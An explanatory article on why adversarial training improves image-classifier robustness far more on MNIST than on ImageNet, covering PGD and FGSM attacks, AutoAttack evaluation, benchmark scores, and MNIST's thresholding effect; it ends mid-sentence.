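# Why adversarial training helps less on ImageNet than on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

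## Adversarial training and the image datasets used to test it

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Classifiers that do very well on ordinary pictures often fail when someone alters a picture by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call a picture an adversarial example if it has been changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples that an attack generates against it during training. Standard training uses only unmodified images. By 2017 adversarial training had made classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset highly resistant to attack, but it has helped much less on photographs.

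The best-known adversarial example is an altered picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, by raising or lowering the picture's pixel values by 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. According to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiology that reprints the images, the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, and a person sees no difference. The attack worked because it chose whether to raise or lower each value so that the effects on the network's output added up. Random noise of the same size would usually do very little, because its effects tend to cancel.

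### How to measure the change and the damage

Comparing defences requires a rule for how much the attacker may change. Scale every pixel value to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), so that one level of an 8-bit image is 1/255. An image x is then a list of d numbers, where d is the input dimension: the number of pixel values, counting each colour channel. The attacker adds a second list, δ, of the same length. Two ways of measuring δ dominate the field:

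- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel value;
- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, measured in the chosen norm. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. An ℓ2 budget allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them, but not both. Values of ε in the two norms can't be compared directly. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.3 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.3 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, whereas changing a single pixel by 0.3 gives 0.3 in both norms.

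In principle, the perturbation budget should be small enough that the correct label stays the same. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, adopts thresholds from earlier work for this reason. The ℓ∞ budget also has a hard upper limit, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any image into a uniform grey square that no classifier can label.

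Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The robustness gain is the robust accuracy of a model with adversarial training minus that of a model with standard training, at the same budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change, but Croce and colleagues point out that this calculation is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for it is known, even for a network with a single layer. The measured score is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because trying a better attack can lower the score but never raise it.

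### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Standard training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y of the image x. With the usual cross-entropy loss it is simply −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a small change to this goal:

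min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E stands for the average over images and their labels. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that most increases the current network's loss. The minimum outside is the trainer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under the worst change. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald. The formula is appealing because it does not depend on a particular attack. If the loss is small at the worst point within the budget, it is small at every other point within it too.

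For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so everything depends on the approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the cheapest one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel the direction that raises the loss, and then moves every pixel the full distance ε in that direction:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

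FGSM would be the best possible attack under an ℓ∞ budget if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. The loss is often close enough to linear over a tiny budget, but not over a larger one. Mądry and colleagues found that with larger budgets, a network trained on FGSM examples overfits to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and has no resistance to an attack that takes several smaller steps.

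That stronger attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps to increase the loss while staying within the budget. One step of PGD adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images. For each image x, draw a random starting change δ with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Run x + δ through the network, compute the loss, and work out its gradient with respect to the pixels, leaving the weights alone. Keep only the sign of each entry.
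3. Move each entry of δ by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project. Wherever an entry of δ has gone beyond ε or −ε, pull it back to that limit, and wherever a pixel of x + δ has left the range from 0 to 1, pull that back too. Return to item 2 until the chosen number of attack steps is complete.
5. Give the network the final x + δ with the original label y, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower it.

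For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of 2/255 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3. In both cases the steps add up to more than the limit, so the attack can reach the limit and then keep searching along it for a perturbation that increases the loss further. With seven attack steps, each weight update takes eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in standard training.

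Adversarial training updates the weights as though the adversarial example were fixed, even though a change in the weights would change the best attack. Danskin's theorem implies that this is valid if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the defence of the procedure is empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the runs on a given image ended at very similar losses, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone.

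### Why weak attacks flatter a model

A failed attack raises a model's measured robustness, whatever the reason for the failure. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies the fixed step size as one of two common reasons why ordinary PGD fails on models that are not robust. The loss rises for a few iterations and then levels off below the highest value it could reach, so withstanding a longer PGD run is weak evidence that a model is robust.

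PGD can also fail in a way that is harder to notice, when the gradient vanishes. A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. If the correct class has a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero, and the computer's limited precision may round it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying every logit by a large constant has this effect without changing the model's decisions, so a model can look robust merely because its logits are large. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant.

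AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. It runs them in sequence, each on the images where the earlier attacks failed to fool the model, and counts the model as robust only on images where all four fail.

The first attack is Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss. It begins with a large step of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and goes back to the best point so far.

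Next comes APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. For a target class t the loss is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

where z_y and z_t are the logits of the correct class and the target, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Multiply all the logits by a constant and it cancels, which removes the trick with large scores.

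The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), also aimed at nine target classes, searches for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary into another class. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget. Square Attack uses no gradients, so hiding a model's gradients cannot defeat it. It makes random changes to the image and uses only the model's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

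Croce and Hein ran their set of attacks on 49 published models without random components. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than ten percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues lost only about one point on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, so the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues was not far off for their own models, but it was a poor guide to other people's. On eight of the nine MNIST models, Square Attack lowered accuracy more than any of the three gradient-based attacks did, which is a reason to distrust MNIST figures that rest on PGD alone.

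AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a model for which running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one cut the measured robust accuracy by more than half. For this reason, RobustBench excludes types of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust, such as those that make random choices at test time, and invites attacks designed for particular models. With these precautions, AutoAttack has become the usual way to measure robustness, and Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) call it the standard benchmark in *Does simple trump complex?*

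### The five datasets

| Dataset | Image size | Colour channels | Input dimension | Classes | Training images | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28 | 1 | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28×28 | 1 | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | no common standard |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 3 | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 8/255 (about 0.031) |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 3 | 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 | 8/255 (about 0.031) |
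| ImageNet | 224×224 (usual crop) | 3 | 150,528 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 4/255 (about 0.016) |

MNIST is a set of handwritten digits that LeCun, Cortes and Burges drew from a larger American collection. In *The MNIST Database*, they recommend it to people who want to try out methods with little data preparation. According to Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*, the makers shrank black-and-white originals to fit a 20×20 pixel box and centred each one in a 28×28 frame.

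*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) copies MNIST's image format exactly but replaces the digits with product photographs from the online shop Zalando, such as shirts, coats, sandals and bags. These images are harder to classify even without an attacker. The best support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) in the paper's comparison reached 97.8% clean accuracy on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST. Neither the AutoAttack evaluation nor RobustBench covers Fashion-MNIST, so it has no attack budget as well established as MNIST's 0.3.

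CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny colour photographs. CIFAR-10 has broad classes such as airplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images but ten times as many classes, some of them closely related (maple, oak, palm, pine and willow are separate classes). It therefore has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). RobustBench also uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for both datasets.

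In this literature, "ImageNet" nearly always means the 1,000-class subset described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), not the full collection of 14 million pictures. The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and 120 of the classes are dog breeds. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images, far fewer than a class in CIFAR-10. The photographs vary in size, so the input dimension depends on how researchers crop or shrink them. The common choice is 224×224, which Wang, Li and colleagues use for the last stage of training in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Attacks at this size are slow, so researchers usually measure robust accuracy on a sample of ImageNet images. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues used 5,000.

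Under the budgets in the last column, an attacker on MNIST may change each pixel about 19 times as much as an attacker on ImageNet. That by itself would seem to make MNIST harder to defend, but the datasets differ in other ways too. An ImageNet crop has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, and ImageNet has 100 times as many classes. Its images are colour photographs of objects in varied surroundings, while MNIST's are centred pen strokes. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, and CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10, but each pair still differs in more than one respect. Comparing results across these datasets therefore doesn't isolate which difference matters.

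## How large the gap is on the standard benchmarks

The gap between datasets appeared in the first successful experiments. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, both with PGD, and then attacked them. The MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, it still classified 89.3% correctly under the paper's strongest attack, which took 100 PGD steps from each of 20 random starting points. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean photographs correctly, but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, even though the budget was just 8/255.

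The MNIST network also did better than the CIFAR-10 network against easier attacks. Against FGSM, the MNIST network's accuracy was 95.6% and the CIFAR-10 network's was 56.1%. When the attacker could not see inside the network and had to build adversarial examples on a separately trained copy, the accuracies were 95.7% and 64.2%.

Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The same MNIST network reached 99.2% clean accuracy with standard training, only 0.4 percentage points more than with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by nearly eight points from the 95.2% reached with standard training. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it.

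### Scores today

The CIFAR-10 network from 2017 now ranks 79th on RobustBench, with 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best model has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, after training on an extra 300 million synthetic images. Robust accuracy rose fairly steadily in between, with the best entries from 2019, 2020 and 2023 scoring 59.53%, 65.87% and 71.07%. Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, where the top RobustBench model at the same budget of 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

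Robust accuracy has risen the most on ImageNet. In the collection of models that Croce and colleagues maintain alongside the leaderboard, the best entry from 2019 scores 29.22% at a budget of 4/255, the best from 2020 scores 38.14%, and the current leader scores 59.68%. Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy by training a billion-parameter model on more than a billion images from the web. Their model isn't in the collection, but they used AutoAttack and 5,000 test images, as RobustBench does, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points. The test dataset and the budget stayed the same as robust accuracy rose from 29% to 71%, so at least 42 points of ImageNet's earlier shortfall came from how people trained their models, not from a limit set by the images.

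| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Longest possible change in ℓ2 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2017 network) | 0.3 | 8.4 | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.7 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 1.7 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.1 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The MNIST row differs from the others because RobustBench has no MNIST track, so there is no public record of MNIST results that other people keep updating and testing with attacks. The 89.3% figure is a 2017 result under PGD, and AutoAttack lowers it by about a point. It comes from a small network trained with the first version of the method. Later methods may well do better, in which case the table understates MNIST's lead.

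Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports a higher CIFAR-10 figure than the leaderboard's after replacing the last layer of several leading models. The new layer scores each class by how far the network's internal features lie from a typical example of that class, instead of multiplying the features by a set of weights, on the theory that distances react less to small disturbances. With this layer, the leading CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while its clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The best robust accuracy with the new layer was 43.1% on CIFAR-100 and 60.6% on ImageNet.

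These numbers are best kept out of the table for now because they rest on Wang's own attack, and defences of this kind have a poor record. The new layer computes part of its "typical examples" from the other images in the batch, using the network's own predictions as labels. A tiny change to the input can flip those predictions abruptly, which makes gradient attacks less effective. Wang acknowledges this and designed an attack to get around it, which runs against smoother stand-ins for the model and finishes with Square Attack. MeanSparse, another add-on for trained models, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under plain AutoAttack. An attack adapted to it lowered that to 73.10%, below the 73.71% that RobustBench gives for the same model without the add-on.

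### Fashion-MNIST has no agreed score

Robust accuracy is hardest to establish on Fashion-MNIST, even though it should be the most informative dataset here because it shares MNIST's format. It has no leaderboard or standard perturbation budget, so researchers choose their own networks, budgets and attacks, and their results are seldom comparable.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) trained a small network in three ways: with standard training, and with adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The training attack was PGD with 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and the loss weighted clean and adversarial images equally. The test attack also took 20 steps, from three random starting points. Clean accuracy ranged from 84% to 92%, depending on the training.

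Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged, so none of these classifiers can score above 92% at any budget. Durgule's network and the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues both have two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, though the latter has an extra layer of 1,024 units on top. The MNIST network kept 98.8% clean accuracy after adversarial training at a budget of 0.3. Clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is thus at least about seven points lower, even with smaller training budgets, a similar network, and the same number of pixels, classes and training images.

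Durgule mainly examined whether the path an attack takes can reveal how robust a model is, and found that for the most part it can't. The average rise in the loss and the steadiness of the gradient's direction looked similar in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The networks did differ in the number of steps the attack needed before the first wrong label. For this comparison, the large differences in robust accuracy matter because they show that a Fashion-MNIST score means very little without its budget, even when the images and network are the same.

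### What the budget does to a score

Of the four datasets in the table, MNIST has the classifier with the highest score, even though its attacker appears to be by far the strongest, with an ℓ∞ budget 9.6 times CIFAR-10's and 19 times ImageNet's. If it is, the true gap is much bigger than the 18 points between 89.3% and 71.0%.

The ℓ2 norm gives a different ranking. An attacker who changes every pixel value by the full budget makes a change of length 8.4 on MNIST, about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and about 6.1 on a 224×224 ImageNet picture. By this measure the MNIST attacker is only 1.4 times as strong as the ImageNet attacker. CIFAR-10, which has twice ImageNet's budget in ℓ∞, has less than a third of it in ℓ2. (Wang and colleagues also trained their record model briefly on 336×336 images, and at that size the ImageNet figure would be 9.1, more than MNIST's.)

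We can't tell from either norm alone which attacker has the easier job, because that also depends on how far apart the classes are. A change of length 6 may be large compared with the distance between two handwritten digits but small compared with the distance between two photographs. It is safer to compare different budgets on the same dataset.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) studies single-step adversarial training, in which the attack on each training image takes one step. It tests one type of network, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 at several budgets under AutoAttack. With the paper's own method, robust accuracy was 76.14% at 2/255, 62.12% at 4/255 and 42.43% at 8/255. Clean accuracy at the same budgets was 89.02%, 85.71% and 79.81%. Halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 therefore raised robust accuracy by about 20 points, more than the best CIFAR-10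 models gained between 2019 and 2024. The choice of attack also mattered, though less. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps, almost nine points higher than under AutoAttack.

The norm can matter just as much. Croce and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 models from the same 2023 paper with the same architecture. The ℓ∞ model scores 70.69% at a budget of 8/255, and the ℓ2 model scores 84.97% at a budget of 0.5, which allows much less total change to the image.

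Reducing every attacker's budget to ImageNet's 4/255 could not lower robust accuracy, because every change within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. The 2017 MNIST network would therefore score between 89.3% and its clean accuracy of 98.8%, about 18 to 28 points above the ImageNet record. The best CIFAR-10 model would score between 73.71% and 93.68%. Linear interpolation gives roughly 84%, which is only a guess, but it suggests that ImageNet's smaller budget accounts for much of the near tie between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in the raw scores.

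Before large-scale training, robust accuracy at equal budgets was much lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. *Fast is better than free* (2020), which also trains with one-step attacks, has 55.62% clean and 26.24% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 in the tables of Croce and colleagues. That robust accuracy is 36 points below the 62.12% that one-step training achieved on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. The comparison isn't exact because the networks differ (the ImageNet one is a ResNet-50), but architecture is unlikely to account for 36 points.

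Mądry and colleagues also attacked their trained networks at budgets other than the one used in training. Accuracy stayed the same or improved at smaller budgets, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above the training budget. Its score of 89.3% at 0.3 therefore doesn't imply that it would do almost as well at 0.4.

### Three measures of the benefit

Robust accuracy depends on both how much adversarial training helped and how easy the dataset was to begin with. There are at least three ways to adjust for the starting point, and they don't all put the datasets in the same order.

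| Dataset | Robustness gain (points) | Share of clean accuracy kept | Ordinary mistakes (points) | Mistakes caused by the attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2017 network) | 82.9 to 89.3 | 90% | 1.2 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.7 | 79% | 6.3 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | about 42.7 | 57% | 24.8 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 71.0 | 85% | 16.1 | 12.9 |

Robustness gain is the most direct measure but the least useful at these budgets. Croce and colleagues give standard networks a robust accuracy of 0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the gain equals the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. RobustBench has no standard network for CIFAR-100, but there is little reason to expect one to do better than on CIFAR-10. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues report that FGSM cut the standard network's accuracy to 6.4%. A stronger attack could only lower that number, so the gain is between 82.9 and 89.3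 points. The measure would be more useful at very small budgets, where a standard network still classifies some images correctly.

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of clean accuracy that a classifier keeps under attack. This share is 85% on ImageNet and 79% on CIFAR-10, even though robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network kept only 52%.

One weakness of this ratio is that a classifier can raise it by becoming less accurate on clean images. A program that gives every image the same label keeps 100% of its clean accuracy under any attack. A milder case is a small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard that was designed to be provably robust. It keeps 73% of its clean accuracy, not far from the record model's 79%, but its accuracy is only 44.73% on clean images and 32.64% under attack.

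I find the third measure the most informative of the three for this comparison.

A model's robust error, the percentage of images it gets wrong under attack, has two parts. The first is the percentage it misclassifies even without an attack, which is 100% minus clean accuracy. The second is the percentage it classifies correctly until the attacker changes them, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. If the model starts misclassifying some of those images without an attack, they move from the second part to the first, and its robust error stays the same.

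The best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.3% of images without an attack, and the attack adds 20.0 points, about three quarters of its total error. The record ImageNet model misclassifies 16.1% without an attack, and the attack adds 12.9 points, so more than half of its errors would occur anyway. Under attack, the ImageNet model's error rate is 18.3 points higher than the MNIST model's. Ordinary mistakes account for 14.9 points of that difference, and the attack accounts for only 3.4.

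Older models of modest size show the same pattern. The Robustness library, a software package from 2019, supplied a ResNet-50 for each dataset, and Croce and colleagues list both. The CIFAR-10 model has 87.03% clean and 49.25% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the ImageNet model has 62.56% and 29.22% at 4/255. The ImageNet model's robust accuracy is 20 points lower, although the attack reduces its accuracy by less, 33.3 points compared with 37.8. This smaller drop doesn't show that ImageNet classifiers resist attacks better, because the attack budget is also smaller. But the ImageNet model misclassifies 37.4% of images even without an attack, compared with 13.0% for the CIFAR-10 model, so low robust accuracy on ImageNet is largely due to low clean accuracy.

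### The cost in clean accuracy

Some of those ordinary mistakes are themselves a result of adversarial training, which usually makes a classifier less accurate on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 models from RobustBench by subtracting the clean accuracy of a model with standard training (a "vanilla" model) from that of the robust model. Choosing the standard model is difficult, and Bunzel tried several. One was the model with the best result for each dataset on Papers with Code, a site that collects published scores. Another was a standard network with the same architecture as the robust one.

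| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean cost against the best standard model (points) | Mean cost against the same or a similar architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

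The larger accuracy gaps reflect both adversarial training and the use of a weaker network. The best standard ImageNet model reaches 91.0%, and hardly anyone has trained a robust model of that kind. When the standard and robust models share an architecture, the mean gap on ImageNet falls to 8.52 points, only about a point more than on CIFAR-10. The gap on CIFAR-100 is much larger, at 17.47 points.

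The matched figures also have problems. For 94 CIFAR models, Bunzel found no published standard score for the exact architecture and used the score of a related one. With only exact matches, the average accuracy drop on CIFAR-100 is smaller, at 13.96 points, but this covers only ten models. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but their standard scores come from an older training recipe, and a newer one would probably make the drop look larger. Many of the robust CIFAR models had extra or synthetic training images that the standard networks did not, which makes the drop on CIFAR look smaller.

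Bunzel also ranks the models by plain AutoAttack, and so lists a MeanSparse model as the most robust in every track. The adapted attacks on RobustBench lower the MeanSparse models' scores by about two to three points. This changes which model ranks first but has little effect on the average drops in accuracy, which are calculated from clean accuracy alone.

At least part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from current training methods, though it is hard to say how much is unavoidable. In Bunzel's yearly averages for ImageNet, the clean accuracy of robust models rises from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS recovers much of the loss by combining a robust network with a standard one. Its RobustBench scores are 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, almost eight points above the top model on clean images and less than one point below it under attack.

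Bunzel's reference scores allow a rough estimate of how much of each robust model's error on clean images comes from making it robust. The ImageNet record model gets 16.1% of clean images wrong and the best standard model gets 9.0% wrong, so robustness adds about 7.1 points. On CIFAR-10, the robust model's error is 6.3%, of which the standard model's error makes up 0.5 points and robustness adds 5.8. On CIFAR-100, the error is 24.8%, with 3.9 points from the standard model and 20.9 added. On MNIST, using the standard version of the 2017 network as the reference, the error is 1.2%, with 0.8 points from the standard model and 0.4 added.

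On these figures, the 18.3-point gap between the MNIST network and the ImageNet record consists of 8.2 points from errors that standard models also make, 6.7 points of clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, and 3.4 points from the attack. The first two numbers could shift by a few points because the standard models differ in design and training data. The 3.4 points apply only to the usual budgets, and the number would be larger if the attacker on ImageNet could change each pixel by as much as the attacker on MNIST.

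## Why MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels make it easy to defend

Adversarial training works far better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, even though an attacker on MNIST may change every pixel by up to 0.3, almost ten times as much as on CIFAR-10. This is largely because MNIST images contain very little grey. Most pixels are either black background (0) or white ink (1), so a classifier can first round each pixel to the nearer of those two values, which erases nearly all of an ℓ∞ attack. This step is usually called thresholding or binarization.

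### How rounding erases an attack

With a threshold of 0.5 and a budget of 0.3, the attacker can move a dark pixel at 0.05 to anywhere between 0 and 0.35, and a bright pixel at 0.95 to anywhere between 0.65 and 1. The dark pixel still rounds to 0 and the bright one to 1, so the rest of the classifier receives the same input as before the attack. But the attacker can move a grey pixel at 0.4 to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7, and so can choose which way it rounds. Rounding amplifies the attack on this pixel, because it turns a change from 0.4 to 0.51 into a change from 0 to 1.

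If pixels are rounded to 0 or 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε cannot flip one whose original value v satisfies |v − 0.5| > ε. When ε is 0.3, this protects every pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The attacker can therefore flip at most about 47 of the 784 rounded pixels.

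### Networks learn thresholds from adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues did not build thresholding into their MNIST network, but it learned a form of thresholding anyway. They inspected its first layer, which has 32 filters. A filter normally combines a small patch of neighbouring pixels. After adversarial training only three of the 32 filters did anything, and each of those had a single non-zero weight, so it merely multiplied every pixel by a constant. Together with the steps that follow it in the network, such a filter computes

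ReLU(αx − β)

where x is the pixel value, α and β are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is zero for every pixel darker than β/α. If a background pixel is more than ε below that cut-off, nothing the attacker does to it reaches the next layer. A second adversarially trained network, which started from different random weights, ended up with the same structure. The network with standard training did not.

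These filters probably also explain why the MNIST network's accuracy drops sharply just above its training budget, ε. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, put the learned cut-off at about ε. An attacker with a slightly larger budget can therefore push black pixels, which make up most of the image, past the cut-off.

If thresholding provides most of the protection, it should protect a network without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by rounding the input of a network with standard training. Their attack, a repeated version of FGSM with a budget of 0.3, caused at most 11.4% error, close to the 10.7% that Mądry and colleagues' network had under its strongest attack. But rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack may fail on such a network even if the network isn't robust.

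Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran a more demanding test in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They attacked each network with many methods, including several that need no gradients, and counted an image as robust only if every attack on it failed. For gradient attacks on the network with rounded inputs, they passed gradients through the rounding step unchanged.

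| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | ℓ2 budget 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Rounded input, no adversarial training | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |

Rounding alone raises robust accuracy from 0% to 64%, almost three quarters of what adversarial training achieves. So the near tie that Tramèr and colleagues reported overstates how well rounding works compared with adversarial training, at least at this perturbation budget. The two defences do tie on the median size of the smallest successful ℓ∞ attack, which is 0.34 for both.

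Adversarial training must therefore teach the network more than thresholds. Mądry and colleagues copied the learned tricks into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled that network on every test image. One likely reason is that a ReLU filter protects only the dark pixels. If the attacker lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, the filter passes the change on, whereas rounding would remove it. The later layers have to learn to handle these dimmed pixels.

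### The protection is mostly limited to ℓ∞ attacks

Thresholding works only if the attacker can't change any one pixel by much. An ℓ∞ budget ensures this, but other budgets don't. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is enough to raise 25 black pixels to a cut-off of 0.3 at once, since 0.3 × √25 = 1.5.

Schott and colleagues used ℓ2 attacks to cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 35%. When they limited only the number of changed pixels, it did worse than the network with standard training. Fooling it took a median of four changed pixels, compared with nine for the standard network. The adversarially trained network also gave confident labels to images that looked like noise. Schott and colleagues concluded that MNIST was far from solved.

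The 35% figure was surprising because earlier ℓ2 tests had used PGD, and the same network kept 88% accuracy against the ℓ2 version of PGD. It kept 37% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label and no gradients. Tramèr and Boneh attribute the difference to the threshold filters. Below the cut-off, a filter's output is flat, so its gradient is zero even when a larger change to that pixel would help the attack. This doesn't distort tests under an ℓ∞ budget, because no permitted change to a black pixel reaches the cut-off. An ℓ2 budget permits changes that do reach it, but PGD misses them because it relies on the gradient.

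Rotating the digits also weakens the defence. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees and then applied their ℓ∞ attack, accuracy fell to 65% for both the network of Mądry and colleagues and the one with rounded input. Rotation alone caused less than 5% error. Adding five random pixel flips to the rotation and attack brought both networks below 50% accuracy.

To remedy this, Tramèr and Boneh trained the same MNIST architecture on three kinds of attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 10, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Accuracy was only about 50% when the attacker could choose whichever of the three worked best on each image. The network had again learned threshold filters, which hid the gradients from the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training, so the training loss was low even though the network was still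 vulnerable.

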